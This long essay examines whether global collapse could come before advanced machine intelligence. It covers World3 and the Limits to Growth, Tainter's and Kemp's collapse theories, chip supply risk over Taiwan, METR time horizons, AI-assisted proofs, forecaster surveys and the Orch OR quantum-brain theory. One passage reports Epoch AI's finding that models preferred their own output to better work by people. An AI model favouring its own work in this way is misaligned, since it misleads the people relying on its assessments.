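In this model, f is the share of capital tied up in extracting resources, v is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, s is the share of output that society reinvests, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose, for illustration, that total capital K is 100, v is 3, s is 25% and d is 5%. If extraction takes 10% of capital, output is 30 and investment is 7.5. Capital grows because investment exceeds the 5 that wears out.

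Miners use the best deposits first, so f rises as resources run down. When f reaches 40%, investment equals 5 and growth stops, and by 60% investment has fallen to 3.3 and capital shrinks.

At 40%, capital is at its peak and still consuming resources, so extraction gets harder, f keeps rising, and industry declines instead of levelling off. This is overshoot, in which growth carries the economy past the level its resources can sustain. In World3, the decline spreads to farming, which depends on industrial investment, so food runs short and the death rate rises.

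Meadows and colleagues tested ways of preventing this collapse in their model. When they held the population constant from 1975, capital kept growing until resource depletion brought industry down. When they also held capital constant from 1985, there was no sudden collapse, but shortages slowly reduced output. A lasting balance required six further changes, including cutting resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels. Average income then settled at about half the US level at the time.

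A more gradual version of these policies kept the model stable if it started in 1975. When it started in 2000, food and resources ran short before 2100. The model used about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it used in 125 years when the policies started in 1975.

The book's argument matters for AI because chip factories, data centres and power stations are industrial capital. If extraction took a growing share of the world's investment, less would be left for them. Meadows and colleagues expected a shortage of non-renewable resources to hit industrialised countries hardest, and those are the countries that build AI.

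Collapse in World3 is broader than the loss of advanced technology across most of the world, because a world much poorer than ours could still make advanced chips. In *The Limits to Growth*, collapse means an uncontrollable fall in population and capital, which might be sudden or gradual and might reach different regions at different times. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes it as later generations being significantly worse off than earlier ones.

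### What fifty years of data can show

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared the 2004 version of World3 with data available in 2019. She looked at ten variables under four scenarios and counted how often each scenario fitted best. When scenarios tied, she counted the result for each of them. No scenario fitted well enough for two of the variables.

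| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens | Best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Resource depletion causes a collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Resources are twice as large | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | As above, with exceptional technical progress | The cost of technology causes a moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | As above, with a deliberate turn away from growth | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

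Most of the model's values were within 20% of the data, which is close for projections of this kind. But the two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, and only one ends in collapse, so Herrington calls her findings inconclusive about collapse. Both scenarios still imply that growth will halt within about a decade. She also warns that a single new data point could change which scenario fits best for some variables.

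Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model by using a program to vary 35 parameters and keep the values that best matched eight sets of data, most covering the past 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the business-as-usual scenario. In the adjusted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

The date deserves little trust. Adjusting 35 parameters can easily improve a model's fit without making the model more realistic, and one of the adjusted values is impossible because it puts 102% of people in the labour force. The fit also got worse for food per person and human welfare. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only during growth, because a collapsing society would reorganise itself. No worldwide collapse is visible nearly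 three years into their window.

The two studies also disagree about what would end growth. Nebel and colleagues found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted the data slightly better than its high-resource variant, which points to resource depletion. Herrington found the reverse, which points to pollution. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already noted that resources and pollution are the two hardest parts of the model to check. In Herrington's comparison, World3's pollution level was about 20% too low on one measure and about 60% too high on another.

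A more basic problem is that nearly all the data come from a period of growth. Someone who had extended the rising trends in 1972 would also have matched much of the data. World3 differs in predicting that the trends will turn down, and data from before any downturn can't test that.

Critics have also asked how much of the downturn comes from the model's settings. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 analysis which found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results. Nebel and colleagues reply that every variation they tried still overshot and collapsed. This suggests that the pattern comes from the model's structure rather than from particular parameter values, but the real economy may not have that structure.

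Economists such as Robert Solow thought it doesn't, because World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it or find a substitute, so f in the equation above need not keep rising. Herrington answers that governments still subsidise fossil fuels and don't make polluters pay the full cost of the damage. That is a good answer for pollution, which usually has no market price, but a weaker one for metals and fuel, which are bought and sold. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the 1972 book, later accepted that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than in the business-as-usual scenario, and expected greenhouse gases to end growth instead.

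### The rising cost of complexity

World3 has no governments, armies or bureaucracies, which are central to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, soldiers, irrigation systems and laws, all of which take energy and resources to maintain.

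People try the cheap and effective solutions first, so each further investment tends to bring a smaller benefit. Suppose a kingdom's first thousand officials raise the harvest by 10,000 tonnes and the next thousand raise it by 2,000. The harvest is still growing, but the marginal return, meaning the benefit from the latest addition, has fallen by four-fifths. Eventually the kingdom spends more and more just to keep things as they are.

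Tainter thinks this makes a society vulnerable in two ways. First, it uses up its reserves on everyday costs, so it has nothing left for a drought or an invasion that it could once have survived. Rome recovered from terrible defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but centuries later, when its costs were far higher, it could not recover from smaller shocks. Second, people in the provinces pay higher taxes for worse roads and weaker defence, and begin to see an advantage in breaking away. Tainter writes that once a society reaches this stage, collapse is "a mathematical likelihood" given enough time.

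The theory is relevant to AI because Tainter includes research among the activities with diminishing returns. Later discoveries cost more than early ones because they need expensive specialists, and they have narrower uses. If AI research follows this pattern, each advance will cost more until society can't afford the next one. But AI could also reverse the pattern by making research cheaper. Tainter makes a similar exception for new sources of energy, which can support more complexity.

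*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) connects Tainter's theory to resource depletion, using a model in which a society lives off a series of energy stocks and uses them up. But we can't work out from either the theory or this link to energy how far along the curve today's world is, because complexity has no agreed unit.

Tainter defines collapse as a simplification that takes no more than a few decades, but John Michael Greer objects in *How Civilizations Fall* that many of Tainter's own examples took centuries. A decline that slow might leave AI developers plenty of time to finish. Tainter is also less pessimistic than his theory suggests. Utah State University quotes him as saying that "humanity tends to muddle through", and he notes that global connections allow countries to rescue one another as well as to fall together.

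### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, puts more of the blame on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Rome was one, and he thinks "civilisation" is too flattering a word for it. He defines societal collapse as the relatively rapid and lasting breakdown of government, the economy and population together.

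In a *Guardian* interview, Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025), Kemp explained how societies collapse. A few people who crave status compete for wealth, weapons and power. As they take more from everyone else, corruption and infighting grow, public health suffers, and a small group makes the important decisions badly. War, disease or a change in the climate then causes the weakened society to collapse. Kemp says rising inequality came before the collapse of the Western Roman Empire, the Han dynasty in China and the lowland Maya cities.

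Kemp's book draws on a database of more than 300 states over 5,000 years. On average, the states lasted 326 years, and empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. These figures do not predict how long industrial civilisation will last. Kemp stresses that most states ended without a societal collapse, often because another state took over. The collapses that did happen were regional, so none removed advanced technology from most of the world.

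Earlier collapses were not always bad for ordinary people. After Somalia's government fell, maternal mortality dropped by 30% within a decade, and extreme poverty also declined. Kemp thinks the next collapse would be very different. It would be global, because countries now depend on a single economic system. Rulers trying to hold on to power would have nuclear weapons. Many people went back to farming when earlier states fell, but most of us could not do so now.

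This is a good argument that a global collapse would be terrible, but it doesn't show that one is likely before AI arrives. A network that spreads failures can also carry food, money and spare parts to places in trouble. Kemp thinks self-destruction is the most likely outcome but says nobody can put a date on it, and the claim that collapse will come first depends on when it happens.

Kemp also treats AI as a possible cause of collapse. This would support the claim that civilisation collapses first only if the collapse were caused by AI less capable than advanced machine intelligence, such as automated weapons that started a war.

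### What a war over Taiwan would interrupt

AI could also stall without any collapse, because very few companies can make the chips it runs on. ASML, a Dutch company, alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and it buys their mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses the machines to make processors for Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those processors. TSMC then joins processor and memory in one package, mostly in Taiwan.

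The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which use processes below 10 nanometres. South Korea had the other 8%. New factories elsewhere have since reduced Taiwan's share, but it still makes most of the leading AI processors.

A blockade of Taiwan could halt its processor production without damaging any factories, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and chip-making requires a steady supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and technical support. An invasion could do more lasting harm by wrecking the factories or scattering the engineers who know how to run them. Even if the lithography plant in the Netherlands and the memory plants in South Korea were untouched, far fewer processors would be made.

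AI development would slow rather than stop. Data centres would keep running their existing chips, and researchers could go on improving their algorithms. Suppose the world's total AI computing power had been doubling every year. If all chip production then stopped for three years, developers would have an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise have had, but still nearly as much as on the day the war began.

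Those installed chips are the most useful stockpile. Spare chips would help for a while, but AI companies usually start using new chips as soon as they can, and a chip in storage loses value as better ones appear. Stocks of memory and chemicals would help only factories outside the war zone.

New factories are a better answer, but a slow one. TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. In 2025 it raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion and said Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Intel and Samsung also have advanced plants outside Taiwan. But processors made in Arizona still need packaging, and at first TSMC sent them back to Taiwan for that step.

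Replacing Taiwan's output could therefore take years, but the delay alone would not cause civilisation to collapse. That would take a much wider war, such as a nuclear exchange between the United States and China.

### A century of failed predictions

Sceptics point to earlier warnings of collapse that did not come true. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, traces such warnings back to the First World War in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war populations within about a decade. The biologist Paul Ehrlich later predicted that mass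 starvation would come in the 1970s, and that didn't happen either.

Landau-Taylor counts *The Limits to Growth* among the failed predictions, since food, metals and fossil fuels are more abundant now than in 1972. He thinks people usually lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, without anyone admitting that the prediction was wrong.

The record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates for collapse, and the recoveries show that industrial societies can survive more damage than their citizens expect. The record is weaker evidence about dangers the world has not yet experienced, such as full-scale nuclear war. Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's destructive power keeps growing, and that this might lead to disaster in five, fifty or five hundred years.

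He is also too quick to dismiss *The Limits to Growth*. Herrington points out that the 1972 book predicted that growth would end before 2100 if nothing major changed, not that resources would run out by 1990, as critics often claim. The downturns in its graphs come after 2000. Its 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, made a riskier prediction. According to a summary of the book, the most likely result of carrying on without significant changes was collapse "within another few decades". More than three decades have passed since then. If world industry and food supplies are still growing in the late 2030s, either business-as-usual scenario will be hard to defend.

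## The case that ordinary computers are enough

The longer advanced machine intelligence takes to arrive, the more likely civilisation is to collapse first, but it may not be far off. By December 2026, AI systems on ordinary chips had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and could complete many software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. They were still worse than people at much other work, but those who think ordinary computers are enough expect further progress of the same kind to close the gap.

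### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and treats the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

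p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task of length t, and k controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a task of length h/4.

A time horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, measured by how long people take to do them. The AI usually takes several times less time. It also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task near its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

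*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated the best model's horizon in March 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best model's would have reached only about six hours by then.

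The figures are rough. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and notes that METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

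Time horizons can also be used to test tim_dettmers's prediction that ordinary computers have about a hundredfold improvement left. The best horizon grew about thirtyfold between March 2025 and November 2026, although the change of tasks makes this comparison imprecise. Two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent rate, would bring the total growth above a hundredfold.

### Theorems and codes

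Mathematics is a good test of whether hard reasoning needs quantum computers, because Penrose chose it as his example of something no algorithm can do. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In October 2026 AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved Riemann's original proposal.

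Alpöge released the full proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, puts the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore better evidence of what a person and an AI can do together than of what the AI could do alone.

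A second proof needed less human help. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, the mathematical setting of quantum mechanics, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving the space's points around. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

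A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it proves the intended theorem. For *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch, ran it through three separate checkers, and also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

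Quantum computers are best known for codebreaking, and this announcement doesn't remove the huge advantage that a large one would have at factoring with Shor's algorithm. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used code that depends on the difficulty of factoring.

All these models, and the programs that checked the proofs, ran on ordinary chips. No quantum computer yet built could run a large language model. So hard reasoning doesn't need qubits, at least in mathematics. Lean is a formal system of the kind to which Gödel's theorem applies, and a machine has now helped to find a proof in it that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Penrose could still say that Claude doesn't understand what it proves.

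Even if human brains use quantum effects and these models learned to reason from text that people wrote, it doesn't follow that machine intelligence needs quantum computing. If a network on ordinary chips can learn from human writing and then solve problems that no human had solved, it doesn't need whatever physical process produced the writing.

The proofs don't settle whether the remaining steps to advanced machine intelligence require quantum computers. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems deserve years of effort, and most mental work isn't mathematics. Some ability that AI still lacks could in principle depend on quantum computation. That would be more plausible if AI's current failures looked like problems that quantum computers are good at.

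### What quantum computers would not fix

The widest gap is in work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, but the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

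Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar problems when it gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

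The way developers train the models explains these weaknesses fairly simply. In reinforcement learning, a program marks each of the model's attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can mark a Lean proof, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic marking is easy, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

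A quantum computer might speed up some of the calculations in training, but it would not supply the missing scores for tasks that are hard to judge, such as predicting which of two research plans will turn out better. More human feedback might help, as might better ways of turning a vague standard into something a program can score, and ordinary computers can use both.

Hong's results also suggest that training matters more than the type of chip. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although both run on ordinary chips and score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If a different training recipe can make a 17-point difference, it is too early to attribute the remaining shortfall to the hardware.

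*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI is less capable than METR's chart implies. Naam, an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their own companies. He estimates that the models can handle, with an 80% success rate, real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results give figures 33 and 41 times as high.

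Both measurements can be right, because they cover different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a newly hired contractor could start on them at once. Tasks inside a company depend on past conversations, unfinished code and what colleagues want. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work for an experienced employee. But a lack of background information is a reason to give the model better records and memory, neither of which requires qubits.

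How much Naam's 33-fold gap matters depends on the rate of progress. The gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real tasks doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's METR-based estimate in about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. If the slower growth continues, AI could be doing year-long programming projects while still needing supervision in an ordinary office job.

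Other failures involve things that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people answer easily but at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

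Ordinary independent errors are enough to explain the drop in consistency. A system that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently will get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time. One standard remedy is to ask three times and take the majority answer, which would cut a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. This doesn't work if the model misreads a picture the same way every time. A quantum computer wouldn't remove the need for repetition, because its readouts are also partly random, so its users often repeat calculations too.

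Vision is even less likely to benefit from quantum computing. A photograph is a large block of ordinary data, and loading such data is one of the main obstacles to machine learning on a quantum computer. The models already interpret images well enough to answer most of the exam's questions, so their mistakes look more like gaps in training than a limit of ordinary chips.

### When forecasters expect it

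Forecasts of when AI will match people are hard to compare because each survey sets a different threshold. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, including conference participants and highly cited AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

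| Survey | Polled | What has to exist | Median date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives this century |

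The AI Impacts definition sets a much higher bar than advanced machine intelligence, because it includes physical tasks and cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out most physical work but sets a high standard for every remaining occupation. AI could match skilled people at nearly all mental work some years before it met either definition.

The answers are also sensitive to wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for an even chance of machines that can do every task was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should have been close. The survey is also out of date. Opinions were already changing quickly when it was run. Only a year earlier, AI Impacts had asked researchers the question about tasks and got 2060.

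The surveys' assumptions matter more than their dates for the question of whether civilisation collapses first. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts used the same words. The surveys, like Kruel's interviews, deliberately excluded collapse, so a respondent could have answered 2040 while expecting a nuclear war in 2035.

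The Forecasting Research Institute's condition has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that such AI arrives this century and that, if it does, it is as likely to come before 2047 as after. The reported median is then 2047, but the chance of arrival by that year is 40%. The 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century could include collapse, a permanent ban or a technical obstacle that nobody overcomes.

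People who build AI expect faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded to its August survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but they also have a financial and personal stake in the company's success. Making one such discovery would also be a much lower bar than doing nearly all mental work.

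Some forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive became much shorter in November 2026. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people shortened their estimates after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it growing.

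If AI can eventually do all the research needed to improve AI, progress could become very fast. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. There are good reasons for caution, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR (2026) also thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in October 2026, can fully automate AI research.

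If METR's time-horizon trend continues, with a doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from 27 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in just over six doublings, reaching it in the autumn of 2028. That would apply only to tasks with checkable answers. Advanced machine intelligence by then would also require judgment to improve much faster than Naam's figures suggest. This could happen, particularly if AI speeds up its own development, but slow progress on tasks that are hard to mark would be enough to explain a date in the 2030s or 2040s without any quantum barrier.

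### Electricity, chips and money

Progress on ordinary computers could still stall if developers run out of power, chips or money. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects their use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase.

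Getting power to the right places is a bigger problem than the total amount needed. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency does not expect developers to build them all. It also reports shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. AI's dependence on packaging and memory also makes it vulnerable to a war in East Asia.

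Electricity doesn't yet set a firm limit on training. A training run a hundred times larger than Spiropulu and Neven's 10-gigawatt-hour example would use 1 terawatt-hour, or about 0.2% of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Spread over three months, it would draw a steady 460 megawatts or so, which the largest AI data centres can already provide. Another hundredfold increase would take 46 gigawatts, more than many countries use, so growth on that scale would depend on more efficient chips or algorithms.

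Physics allows chips to be much more energy-efficient than they are now. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation at full speed, more than 200 million times as much. Each operation involves many bits, but even if it had to erase a thousand, the H100 would be using over 200,000 times the minimum. No practical chip will get close to the limit. Engineers may struggle to make transistors much smaller, but they can also save energy by moving data shorter distances, using less precise numbers and designing chips for a single job.

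Money could run out sooner. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

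Much of the AI industry's expansion depends on borrowing. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing of this kind makes it easier for trouble at one company to spread to others.

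A financial crash could delay advanced machine intelligence by years, because developers would cancel data centres and buy fewer chips. It would not show that ordinary computers had reached their limit. Existing data centres would still be usable and probably cheaper, much as the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom remained useful after the companies that laid them went bankrupt. A crash would not give quantum computing an obvious advantage either, since its developers also need patient investors and have much less revenue.

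## Whether the brain computes with quantum effects

The brain is the only system known to have the full range of human mental abilities. If it turned out to be a quantum computer, the claim that machine intelligence needs quantum computing would be much more plausible.

Everything in the brain obeys quantum mechanics, which governs how atoms bond and molecules react, but that doesn't make the brain a quantum computer. A transistor also depends on quantum mechanics, and it still stores an ordinary 0 or 1. The dispute is about whether neurons can keep superpositions intact long enough to calculate with them, and then use the result to change what a person thinks or does.

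### The Penrose-Hameroff theory

Penrose believed that mathematical understanding goes beyond any algorithm, so he needed a physical process that no computer could imitate. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesia researcher at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain it might happen. They published their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in the mid-1990s.

Orch OR concerns microtubules, tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape and move material. Each microtubule's wall is made of 13 columns of the protein tubulin. A tubulin unit can switch between shapes, and Penrose and Hameroff think it can also be in a superposition of two shapes, which would let it serve as a qubit. In their theory, the superposition spreads across many tubulins, which compute together until it collapses.

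Physicists normally explain the loss of a superposition by contact with the surroundings. Penrose adds a second cause. Mass bends spacetime, so an object in two positions at once corresponds to two slightly different spacetimes. He thinks this is unstable and that the superposition collapses by itself after a time

t = ħ/E_G.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E_G is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two versions of the object. Penrose calls this collapse objective reduction. In Orch OR, each collapse is a moment of experience and influences how neurons fire.

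The more tubulins take part, the sooner the collapse comes. According to the critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), Penrose and Hameroff first set the collapse time t at 25 milliseconds to match brain waves of 40 cycles a second, which requires about 20 billion tubulins. In 2014 they also allowed collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then doesn't have to survive as long, but it requires 10¹⁵ tubulins. Based on the review's figures for the whole brain, that is all the tubulin in about ten million neurons.

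### How long a superposition could last

The best-known objection to Orch OR is that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain the quantum coherence the theory requires. Tegmark (1999) quantified this objection in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*.

He started with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of those ions would be on both sides at once, about 10 nanometres apart. Anything that bounces off an ion carries away information about which side the ion is on, and one collision is enough to destroy the superposition. A single ion would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner:

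τ ≈ 1/(NΛ) ≈ 10⁻²⁰ seconds,

where N is the number of ions and Λ is the rate at which each one has collisions. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, which is 17 powers of ten longer.

Tegmark considered a kink in a microtubule's electrical polarisation that travels along the tube and carries about a thousand times the charge of an electron. If the kink were in two places at once, the electric forces between it and the nearest ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, or one ten-billionth of a millisecond.

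In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said Orch OR doesn't need them to be. They argued that his microtubule calculation tested the wrong theory. In Orch OR, the two versions of a tubulin differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, a ten-millionth of the separation Tegmark assumed. Interaction with the surroundings takes longer to destroy a superposition of such similar states. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's much weaker dipole field and accounted for water reducing electric forces. These changes raised the calculated lifetime of the superposition to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

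| Superposition | Estimated by | Lifetime in seconds | Shortfall against one millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ | 17 powers of ten |
| Kink in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ | 10 powers of ten |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 2 powers of ten |
| The same, shielded by a gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | None |

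Hagan and colleagues can close the gap with the 25 milliseconds in the original theory only by assuming that a gel protects the superposition. Actin, another structural protein, can set into a gel inside neurons, and they assume that this gel orders the water around a bundle of microtubules and keeps disruptive ions hundreds of nanometres away. They cite evidence that the gel forms, but no measurement showing that it protects a quantum state. Without the gel, the superposition still falls short of 25 milliseconds by a factor of 250 to 2,500.

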